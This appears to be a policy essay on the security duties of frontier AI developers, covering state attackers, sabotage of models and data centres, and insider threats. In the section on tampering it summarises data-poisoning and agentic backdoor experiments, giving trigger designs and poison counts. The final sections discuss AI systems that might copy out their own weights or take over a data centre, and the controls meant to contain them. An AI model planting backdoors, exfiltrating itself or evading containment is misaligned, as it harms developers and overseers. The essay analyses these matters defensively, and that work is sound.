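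*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewritten policy, says that Anthropic's own security must again cover insiders. It also says that the policy's recommendations for the industry refer to SL4 and cover insiders as senior as the chief executive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial paraphrase of the company's announcement, says that Anthropic cited RAND's finding that strong protection against states was "currently not possible". Anthropic therefore appears to have dropped its exclusion of insiders and to treat defence against leading state groups mainly as something the industry should do together.

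Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels directly. As Nevo described its framework in 2025, the company planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover attacks by cybercrime syndicates, insiders or states. The company reserved higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is harder to place on the scale. In 2025, Nevo criticized it for containing no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with requiring extra safeguards during development once a model reaches, or is forecast to reach, the "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company releases it. But the commentary finds the details vague or missing. Because the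 framework does not specify which attackers OpenAI must withstand, it rules none out, but outsiders also cannot tell whether the company has fallen short.

### Firms, states and the most dangerous thief

The practical argument for limiting a company's duty to OC3 is that a company can't do much about most of the methods available to a state. A state can intercept communications, place an agent among job applicants, threaten an employee's relatives and keep trying for years. A company has no spies to warn it, has no power to punish the attacker and can't search government records when it hires. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority, and only a government can carry one out. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth. Some of the agenda's writers work for a company that sells AI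 security services and could profit from such partnerships, and two of them part-own it, though that interest hardly explains the preference for deterrence.

A duty that no one can meet may also do harm. A company that expects to be in breach whatever it spends has less reason to spend anything, and a court might weaken the standard until somebody could meet it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the requirements become stricter as models become more dangerous. Companies would seek advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect that protecting training methods at the upper levels might require government support and years of preparation.

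The opposing argument is that excluding states would leave out the thieves who could do most with the weights. A ransomware gang that stole a leading model would have trouble finding the computing power to exploit it fully, whereas a rival state could use it in weapons programmes or to speed up its own AI research. Nevo adds that the market won't provide this protection. Two common reasons for regulation apply here. If a foreign power plants hidden code for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits are unaffected, and a developer that is alone in paying for strong security falls behind its competitors.

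Attackers at the OC3 limit may also be growing more capable. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The commentary suggests that the newest models may rival some of the best-resourced human attackers. If a gang can rent skills that only a state once had, a duty to withstand only "criminals" will either become much harder to meet or cover only the less competent ones. The commentary therefore proposes that companies protect their riskiest internal models against at least OC4.

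These positions are closer than they look, because a law can cover a threat without making one party responsible for defeating it. The law could require a developer to isolate its weights, report suspicious contact with its staff and let government testers in, and require a state agency to share intelligence and help with vetting. Neither side can comfortably accept a clause that excludes state attackers without specifying who will deal with them.

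Sharing the task with the state creates risks from the state itself. RAND assumed that the attacking state was foreign and wanted to stay hidden, and warned that companies would find it far harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. In such a country, the agency that vets a company's guards may want a copy of the weights. Even a government that would not steal the weights might expect influence over the model in return for its help.

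### Design basis threats and graded protection

Nuclear regulators answer this question mainly with a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that a facility must be able to withstand. The state assesses who might try to steal nuclear material or damage a plant, then the regulator decides how many attackers to assume, with what weapons, skills and inside help. The operator designs its defences against that description, and the regulator tests them, for example through regular mock assaults on American nuclear power plants. The regulator publishes the general description but keeps the details secret, because an attacker who knew them could plan an attack that exceeds them.

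The description of the attacker also divides responsibility for defence between the duty holder and the government. In 1967 the American nuclear regulator adopted a rule that a reactor's owner need not design it to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. An objector had worried that two reactors planned in Florida were within reach of Cuba. A federal court upheld the regulator's position in 1968. When the regulator revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001, it limited the description to attackers that a private security force could reasonably be expected to resist. It left defence against hijacked aircraft mainly to other parts of the government, and a federal court upheld that choice in 2009.

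An AI regulator could use much the same method, writing a description of an attacker at about the level of OC3 or OC4 and testing each developer against it before any theft took place. Without such a test, a developer that suffered a theft would probably claim that the thief must have been a state, and nobody could prove otherwise. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises, similar to the mock assaults, in which American intelligence and military cyber units attack important AI systems with the methods of a hostile state. RAND has separately studied how regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get firms to adopt security standards, as possible models for AI.

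This method is harder to apply to AI, however, because no government routinely defends company networks against foreign intelligence services the way an air force defends a nuclear plant against enemy bombers. If an AI law excused developers from resisting OC5, it would have to assign that job to an agency and provide the staff and legal powers to do it. The nuclear process is also slow. The American regulator ordered plants to meet a tougher threat description in 2003 but did not finish the formal rule until 2007. Attack methods that change within months would require a quicker process.

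Graded protection sets stricter standards where a theft would do more harm, so not every duty holder must meet the same one. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, for example, sorts material by type and quantity. Two kilograms or more of plutonium falls in the top category, so guards must watch the store and only people whose trustworthiness has been established may enter it. For between 15 and 500 grams, controlled access to the storage area is enough.

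For AI, a model's measured capability would take the place of weight in kilograms. The company frameworks already work roughly this way. Anthropic's old reason for excluding states suggests that the grade could also depend on which attackers would gain from the theft, as well as on how dangerous the model is. A state with its own biologists may gain little from a model that helps amateurs with biology, so protection against criminals may be enough for that model. The same state might gain a great deal from a model that automates AI research, the main case for which Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft.

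Measuring a model's capability is much less certain than weighing plutonium. Tests can miss abilities, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a company may never test some models that it uses only internally. Those include versions with their safeguards removed, which would be especially useful to a thief. A graded rule would need a default for untested models, and the cautious default is a high grade until tests justify a lower one.

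Together, the two tools allow a regulator to require every covered developer to protect against OC3 attackers, to require OC4 protection for the most capable models, and to require developers to prepare for OC5 attacks without requiring that they defeat them. Setting the thresholds would still require judgement, but the law would at least specify who had to provide each part of the defence.

### The cost to research

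Requiring protection against state attackers would be expensive, but the strongest objection is that it could slow research. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments of American intelligence programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs", that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. By her informal estimate, companies also depend heavily on foreign staff, whom an ordinary clearance system might exclude. A country that imposed SL5 on its developers could slow them down enough to lose its lead, which security against theft is partly meant to protect.

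Advocates of higher security mostly reply that companies should prepare now and decide later, an approach Nevo calls "optionality". Governments and companies would develop secure chips, buildings and vetting methods without having to use them all at once, then adopt them if a model became important enough. He argues that this preparation doesn't in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 draft follows the same reasoning and also reduces the burden by allowing fast experiments outside the weight enclaves. RAND likewise thought that well-designed interfaces could let many people work with a model without being able to copy it.

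Preparing for SL5 without activating it yet is a good answer to the claim that research must slow down today. It answers the objection about cost less well, since a data centre kept ready for an emergency is nearly as expensive as one in use. A company that needs six months to activate SL5 must also recognise the danger at least six months before a capable state steals the weights, because tightening security afterwards won't recover them. A legal duty to prepare would therefore need a trigger, such as a test result, that operates well before the model is finished.

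A law can deal with competition more easily than a single company can. If every developer in a country has to meet the same grade, none loses ground to domestic rivals by complying. That addresses much of Anthropic's reason for making its commitments depend on what other developers do. Developers abroad could still spend less on security unless their own governments imposed a similar duty.

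## Should the obligations cover sabotage?

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of model weights, but a saboteur can make a model untrustworthy or shut down a data centre without stealing anything. Thiergart expects the threat of sabotage to grow as companies begin to automate AI research. She argues that even if China catches up and has less to gain from theft, each side will have more reason to sabotage the other's models. She thinks a project that lost days or weeks while automating research might never recover its position, though she admits nobody knows how long this critical period would last.

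Sabotage of AI takes three main forms, which differ in what the attacker has to reach and who could stop it.

| Form | What the attacker does | What a duty would require | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Changes weights, code or training data so that the model misbehaves | Records of where data came from; checks for altered files; tests for hidden behaviour | Developer |
| Disabling compute | Damages a data centre, or cuts off its power or cooling | Guards and barriers; reserve power and cooling; copies in other places | Data-centre operator |
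| Interference with the hardware supply chain | Alters or destroys chips and other equipment before delivery | Approved suppliers; inspection of deliveries; spare parts | Manufacturers and operators |

### Tampering with models and data

Someone who can write to a weights file can plant errors in a model's answers without changing much else. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment that altered 1.1 per cent of a model's weights to insert false medical facts. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 such facts. The model performed about as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so ordinary tests would probably have missed the change.

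A developer can guard against this kind of tampering fairly well by limiting who can write to the file and computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was computed, so it won't reveal anything an attacker put into the model during training.

Developers gather much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can post. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much of that data an attacker would have to control in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, to teach the model to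 produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as models grow. The results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters instead, at least for a behaviour as simple as producing gibberish. That behaviour is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the study didn't test whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

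Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make models do something more harmful, which was to run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for about 93 per cent of test prompts with one type of trigger, but for only about 10 per cent with another. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

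That 0.1 per cent amounts to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the less effective trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single run. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple fault, but neither study shows that so few could plant a dangerous, lasting one. However, at the 0.1 per cent rate, success rose with model size in every setup, and leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments.

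A duty to prevent "unauthorised alteration of training data" would arguably not cover poisoning through the web. A stranger who posts false pages on his own website, which a developer's software then copies, has not entered the developer's systems or altered anything that belongs to it. The clause would have to cover material that someone deliberately corrupts before the developer collects it.

Such a clause also could not reasonably require the developer to succeed in filtering out poisoned data, since a filter would have to find a few hundred harmful documents among many millions. It could require the developer to record where its data came from, prefer sources it has reason to trust and screen the rest. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, which may catch a harmful command even if poisoned data got through the screening.

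The list of protected assets can also be too short. In May 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Those instructions aren't weights or training data, and a court might not regard them as code, so a drafter who wants to cover this sort of tampering should name them.

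### Why measures against copying do little against sabotage

Limiting outbound data is one of the strongest defences against theft, but it doesn't restrict incoming data, and a tamperer may need to send very little. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues totalled about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. Setting fire to a substation involves no data transfer at all.

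Encrypting stored weights also falls short, because it stops an intruder from reading the file but not from deleting it.

Protections against theft and sabotage overlap mainly in their controls on people and software. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights makes them harder both to copy and to alter, as does the SL5 draft's requirement that only tested and signed code run near them. A developer's guards would also help against an arsonist, but a duty to prevent copying would not require the developer to have reserve power or a second site.

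### Attacks on data centres

In 2021 a Texas man pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after an undercover FBI employee gave him fake explosives. Fences, cameras and guards are a reasonable defence against someone like him, but they were no use against the drones that hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Another drone landed near a third data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used against the fires did further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it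 had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, described failures in banking and payment services.

A cloud company normally expects to keep running if it loses a building. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works for a fire or a local power cut, but a state at war can hit several zones at once, and in the UAE two of the three went offline.

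More than six months later, the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly out of action. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report, counted more than 130 disrupted computing services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each site. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Most customers in the UAE had recovered by using backups or copying data they could still reach. But some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

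These were ordinary cloud sites, so they are an imperfect guide to attacks on AI training centres. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit. The Journal's report puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Backups would also help an AI developer less. It could restore its weights from a copy in another country within days, but a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips would stop until the developer found replacement chips.

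An operator can do little to prevent an attack like this. AP notes that the guards, fences and alarms at data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Officials in the UAE have reportedly suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences nearby. Building underground would add greatly to an already enormous cost, and in most countries only the government could provide drone defences. A duty to keep a copy of important data in a distant region would cost much less, and it would have saved the data that AWS customers lost.

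The duty is harder to assign for power and cooling, because an attacker can stop a data centre by cutting either one from outside. A law could require the operator to keep enough reserve power and cooling to shut down safely or run for a fixed period. But the operator couldn't be expected to guard a substation that belongs to the electricity company, so that company would need its own duty.

### The hardware supply chain

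A saboteur might also tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list tampering at chip factories as one method a rival state could use. An altered chip might fail early, make occasional errors or contain a deliberate weakness that the saboteur could exploit later. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon after Israel hid explosives in them before they reached Hezbollah, so a capable state can evidently tamper with ordinary electronics on a large scale. No comparable case involving AI chips seems to be public.

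A buyer can control its suppliers, keep records of who handled each shipment and test a sample of chips, but it can't examine the billions of transistors on each chip. Only the manufacturer can watch the production line. If the factory is abroad, a national law may reach it only through the conditions buyers put in their contracts.

Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so data centres will need other safeguards to compensate for parts they can't fully trust. For example, an operator could prevent any single component from giving access to everything else. Present evidence seems to justify a law requiring approved suppliers, custody records and inspection, but little more. If the law also required operators to guarantee that their chips hadn't been tampered with, it would hold them responsible for something they can't check.

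### The threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Some people oppose a general ban on sabotage because they think the threat of sabotage restrains states. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid.

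On this view, the threat of sabotage makes everyone safer, and a treaty that prohibited all sabotage would weaken that threat. A duty to protect doesn't prohibit attacks, but it would weaken the threat just as much if it required defenses strong enough to stop every state.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any state could protect its data centres so thoroughly. Putting a large data centre underground is slow and expensive, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. The Gulf strikes support their view that ordinary sites are vulnerable. But the strikes are weak evidence that the threat of attack deters anyone, because Iran was retaliating in a war and wasn't trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. The strikes had a mixed effect on investment. According to the Journal, OpenAI still hasn't signed a lease for a planned complex in the UAE, while Amazon and Microsoft intend to open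 data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

Critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after it is attacked. Under MAIM, a state would have to act first, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may be unable to tell when a project has become a threat. They might therefore act too late or attack a project that was never a threat.

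*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. It also argues that uncertainty about sabotage makes miscalculation more likely. Covert tampering adds to that risk, because a developer might reasonably suspect a foreign power when a software fault causes a training run to fail.

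Retaliation could also go well beyond AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing threats on this scale have sometimes started preventive wars. A government that loses a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may retaliate against more than the attacker's data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage such projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a form of deterrence. This is a fair answer to the objection that the theory creates the danger. But even if states are likely to sabotage one another, that doesn't mean the law should permit it. States would also still find it difficult to judge a rival's project from outside. This seems the most serious objection, because both restraint and escalation depend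 on that judgement.

### Sabotage as treaty enforcement

A treaty could also authorise sabotage openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt superintelligence development worldwide, has drafted such a treaty. Article XII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, lets a member state take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

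Article XII sets conditions that address some of the objections to MAIM. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, the state taking it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly announce what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews each action.

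That review doesn't have to come before the attack, so one state could attack based on its own reading of the evidence. The draft also assumes that anyone who, without authorisation, breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence. A mistaken estimate of the size of a training run could therefore lead to an airstrike.

The promise not to retaliate binds only members, but MIRI's draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and many lawyers reject the use of force against a danger that isn't yet imminent. The drafters say they aren't well versed in international law and offer the text only as an illustration.

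A treaty with such an article would need an exception in any security obligation it also contained. Otherwise an operator might have to defend its chips against enforcement that its own government had agreed to allow.

### Criminals, states and the operator's duty

A security obligation could require operators to resist sabotage by criminals and leave the question of when states may sabotage each other to the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict. This division works quite well for physical attacks. The operator of the Virginia data centre should be able to keep out a man with a bomb, but few people would say AWS broke a duty by having no air defences in the Gulf. The nuclear convention makes a similar exception for armed forces.

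Separating state attacks from other attacks works less well for tampering, because the victim often can't tell who did it. A criminal and an intelligence officer can post the same poisoned document, and a state can pay a gang to burn down a substation. As with theft, it would therefore be better to define the duty by the attacker's capability than to exclude all "acts of states". The duty would exclude only attacks by a state's armed forces.

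Excluding attacks by the type of weapon used would be simpler, but armed groups and criminals also use drones. A regulator could address this when describing the attacker, for instance by requiring the operator to withstand one small drone but not a military barrage.

If the obligations leave sabotage by states to other laws, some of it may be legal. The UN Charter generally prohibits the use of force, but in wartime a state may lawfully attack military objectives, and a data centre that runs software for an army may be one. Iran's Revolutionary Guards accused American technology companies of contributing to the attacks on Iran. Covert tampering in peacetime may not count as force. These rules also restrain the attacker but don't assign anyone to defend the site, so the security law would still have to name a public body to do so.

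The exclusion should apply only to the duty to prevent attacks. A duty to recover can still apply, because customers need their data just as much whether a drone, a gang or a faulty battery destroys the data centre. The operator would have to keep copies in a distant region and practise restoring them. A developer would also have to keep earlier versions of its model, in case it discovered that someone had tampered with the current one.

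A project that can recover quickly is somewhat harder to deter, and supporters of MAIM might object on that ground. But copies of weights and data don't replace destroyed chips, so an ambitious project would still lose months. A legislature that accepted the deterrence argument could require the copies but not spare computing capacity.

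## Which insiders should be covered, and does an AI system count as one?

Insiders need access to do their jobs, so a developer can't keep them out. It can choose whom to trust, limit what any one person can do alone, and check how people have used their access. Which of these measures a law should require depends on the kind of insider it is meant to stop.

### Four kinds of insider

Companies have five main measures against insiders. Vetting means checking the background of people in sensitive posts. Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a sensitive act alone. Logging keeps an automatic record of who did what. Separation of duties means the person who requests access can't also approve it or edit the records. An outside audit is a review by someone who doesn't work for the company.

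| Insider | What the insider does | Measures that help most | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who steals | Copies files for money, a new employer or a cause | Access limits; logging; a two-person rule for moving weights | Logs achieve nothing if nobody reads them |
| An employee whom outsiders have coerced or planted | Steals or sabotages on someone else's behalf | Vetting; two-person rules | A clean record proves little |
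| An authorised user who misuses a model | Uses it for fraud, hacking or weapons work and takes nothing | Logging of what people ask the model; separate approval for risky versions | Misuse can look like legitimate testing |
| An executive who controls the safeguards | Bypasses them, or orders staff to | Separation of duties; outside audit | Most people who could object are subordinates |

Vetting often misses the ordinary thief, who may develop a motive years after joining the company. A two-person rule suits rare and serious acts, such as moving weights to another system, but it is impractical to require two people every time an engineer opens a design document. The company depends mainly on access limits and logs to protect documents.

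Vetting has a better chance against a planted agent, but Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk. A coerced employee is even harder to detect, since he may have had a clean record until someone threatened his family. In their guide to what developers should tell regulators about the models they use internally, they ask whether staff learn to recognise coercion and have a confidential way to report it. An employee who expects to lose his job for admitting he is being blackmailed will probably keep quiet. A two-person rule also helps, because the blackmailer then has to coerce two people.

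An insider who works for an intelligence service can also draw on its money and tools. Delaney and colleagues therefore want security tests to include an insider working with a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders but not the leading state groups, so a developer could meet that standard and still be vulnerable to an insider working with one of those groups.

Insider misuse needs different controls. Developers typically use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. They also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, to test, for example, how much a model can help with virology. An employee with access to one of these could use it to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon without copying anything. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report how many people can use such versions, whether the company logs every interaction, and whether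 its models refuse clearly harmful requests from staff.

Records of file transfers won't reveal this kind of misuse, so the developer has to record what people ask the model. But a safety tester and a would-be poisoner may type the same questions. The developer can tell them apart more easily if testers have to register each project in advance and get someone else to approve it. How strict the controls should be depends on how much more the internal model helps a malicious employee than models anyone can already use, and restricting it achieves little if the difference is small.

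An executive can defeat most internal controls by giving orders. A chief executive could tell staff to switch off monitoring on one project, or to train a model that secretly favours his interests. A two-person rule is weak protection if the second person works for him. Separation of duties helps if the head of security can refuse the order and go directly to the board. Logs help if the executive can't alter them, for instance because an outside auditor holds a copy. Of these controls, an audit depends least on the executive's subordinates. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so a law might require a regulator to approve the choice.

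A duty to prevent theft covers neither the misuser nor the executive, because neither needs to take anything. Adding "unauthorised use" would cover the misuser but might not cover the executive, because executives give authorisation on the company's behalf and he could claim to have authorised himself. When xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in 2025, outsiders had to take its word that the change was unauthorised.

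The law would therefore have to specify whose approval counts. It could require the board's consent, or notice to a regulator, before anyone disables logging, grants access outside the normal procedure or secretly changes how a model behaves. Executives could fairly object that they must be able to change safeguards, and that a regulator shouldn't second-guess every decision about risk. Limiting the requirement to a short list of acts that executives can't carry out alone and unrecorded would meet much of that objection.

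### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented public case of an insider stealing AI technology is probably that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres and was authorised to see confidential information about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that make thousands of them work together. A duty to protect only model weights would not have covered these files.

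Less than a month after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan, and looked for investors in China. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google had many of the measures a regulator might require. It logged file transfers, checked staff identities in two ways, limited sensitive files to staff who worked with them, and restricted network access for employees travelling to China. It also used automated tools and human analysts to look for suspicious patterns, such as an employee entering an office in one place and logging in from another. Yet Google discovered the main uploads only on 29 December 2023, about 19 months after the first.

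Google had come close to finding the earlier files that same month, when it detected some further uploads. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier files after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

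This account comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to present Google's security favourably, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Still, it suggests which measures matter against a thief with legitimate access. Vetting Ding in 2019 could hardly have revealed plans that seem to date from 2022. Limiting access to people who needed the files didn't stop him, because he needed them. Google was able to reconstruct what had happened from its logs, but a duty to review logs, and to check a person's whole history after the first suspicious transfer, would have been more useful than a duty to keep them.

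A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026).

In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding intended, by late 2023, to make money off that government. The main uploads had ended months earlier.

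The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, as Atkins reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a systematic and brazen theft. Yet his August ruling had called the same theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Atkins's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026). If the August description is right, it is worrying that the uploads continued for almost a year.

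In October 2026 the Justice Department was appealing against the acquittal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The State Department had by then imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

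Even with search warrants and an 11-day trial, prosecutors couldn't convince the judge whom Ding meant to benefit. A developer would usually know much less about an insider's motive. Security obligations should therefore cover anyone with access, whether an ordinary thief or a foreign agent, and leave motive to the criminal law. Ding's short sentence is also a reason not to rely on criminal law alone, since it may not deter someone who hopes to build a company from stolen files.

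### Privacy, discrimination and whistleblowing

Most people monitored under an insider programme have done nothing wrong. Employees may accept records of who opened the weights, but few would accept a search of their private messages, and the law often protects them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights said national courts should consider whether an employee had been told about the monitoring and whether the employer could have used a less intrusive method. American federal law stops most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, which intelligence agencies use routinely. Delaney and colleagues ask for the total number of people a company has flagged, and only as far as employment and privacy law allows.

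These limits need not weaken protection much. Google found the evidence of Ding's uploads in its own network records, without needing to read his personal correspondence. A law could require detailed monitoring of access to protected assets without extending it to the rest of an employee's life.

Because Ding is a Chinese national, a company alarmed by his case might watch its Chinese staff more closely than other employees. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Such scrutiny is also poor security, because it gives less attention to everyone else and makes some employees reluctant to report threats. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics complained that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

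Whistleblowers are harder to accommodate because they may look much like thieves in a log, since both copy confidential documents and give them to someone outside. Whistleblowers may also be the only people who can expose an executive who misuses a model, so a strict ban on unauthorised disclosure could protect the executive, the insider whom other measures are least able to stop. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the company had dismissed him over an alleged leak after he had warned its board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his departure, and outsiders had little way to judge who was right.

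American trade secret law already protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An AI security law could keep that protection and extend it to reports of serious dangers that break no existing rule. The protection wouldn't have to cover weights, since a whistleblower can prove almost any wrongdoing with documents alone.

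Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a published description would help a malicious employee. But staff can't challenge monitoring they don't know about. If the details stay secret, the regulator should check whether the defences are fair as well as whether they work.

### Why an AI system might count as an insider

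Developers now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and check other systems' work. According to Delaney and colleagues, these systems often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls and model weights. A person with the same access would count as an insider.

Thiergart argues that developers should treat AI systems as "novel types of insider threats" and include them in personnel security. She expects such systems to act with more autonomy than security teams have dealt with before. Their goals may also differ from the developer's, in which case a system might copy its own weights out or try to take control of the data centre. She doesn't believe any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

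Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving AI systems and human insiders as separate threats but analyse them in much the same way. For each, a developer should ask whether it has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Either could sabotage AI research, remove the weights or use the model's abilities to cause a catastrophe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they quote, goes further and counts exfiltration and sabotage by models as insider threats.

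Many controls for human insiders also apply to AI systems. A developer can limit an AI system's permissions, log its actions and require human approval for sensitive ones. If no engineer may export the weights alone, it makes little sense to let a program that an engineer started do so.

### Why the label may not fit

An AI system has no legal personality. It can't sign a confidentiality agreement, lose its job or go to prison, so the law can't deter it the way it deters human insiders. A court would also struggle to decide what a program "knew" or "intended", which was hard even for a human defendant like Ding. These are good reasons not to create a criminal offence for AI systems. They matter less to a protective duty, because that duty binds the developer. Such a duty can cover threats that can't themselves be prosecuted, as a building owner's duty to guard against fire does.

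It may also be more accurate to call the failure a safety defect. The developer built and trained the system, so if it copies its weights or attacks a stranger's server, the developer should correct the training or stop using the system. Calling the system an "insider" might let the developer present itself as the victim of a betrayal by its own product. Delaney and colleagues give this view some support. They consider controls alone a fragile defence against a powerful system with harmful goals, and expect evidence about a system's motives to become more important as its abilities grow.

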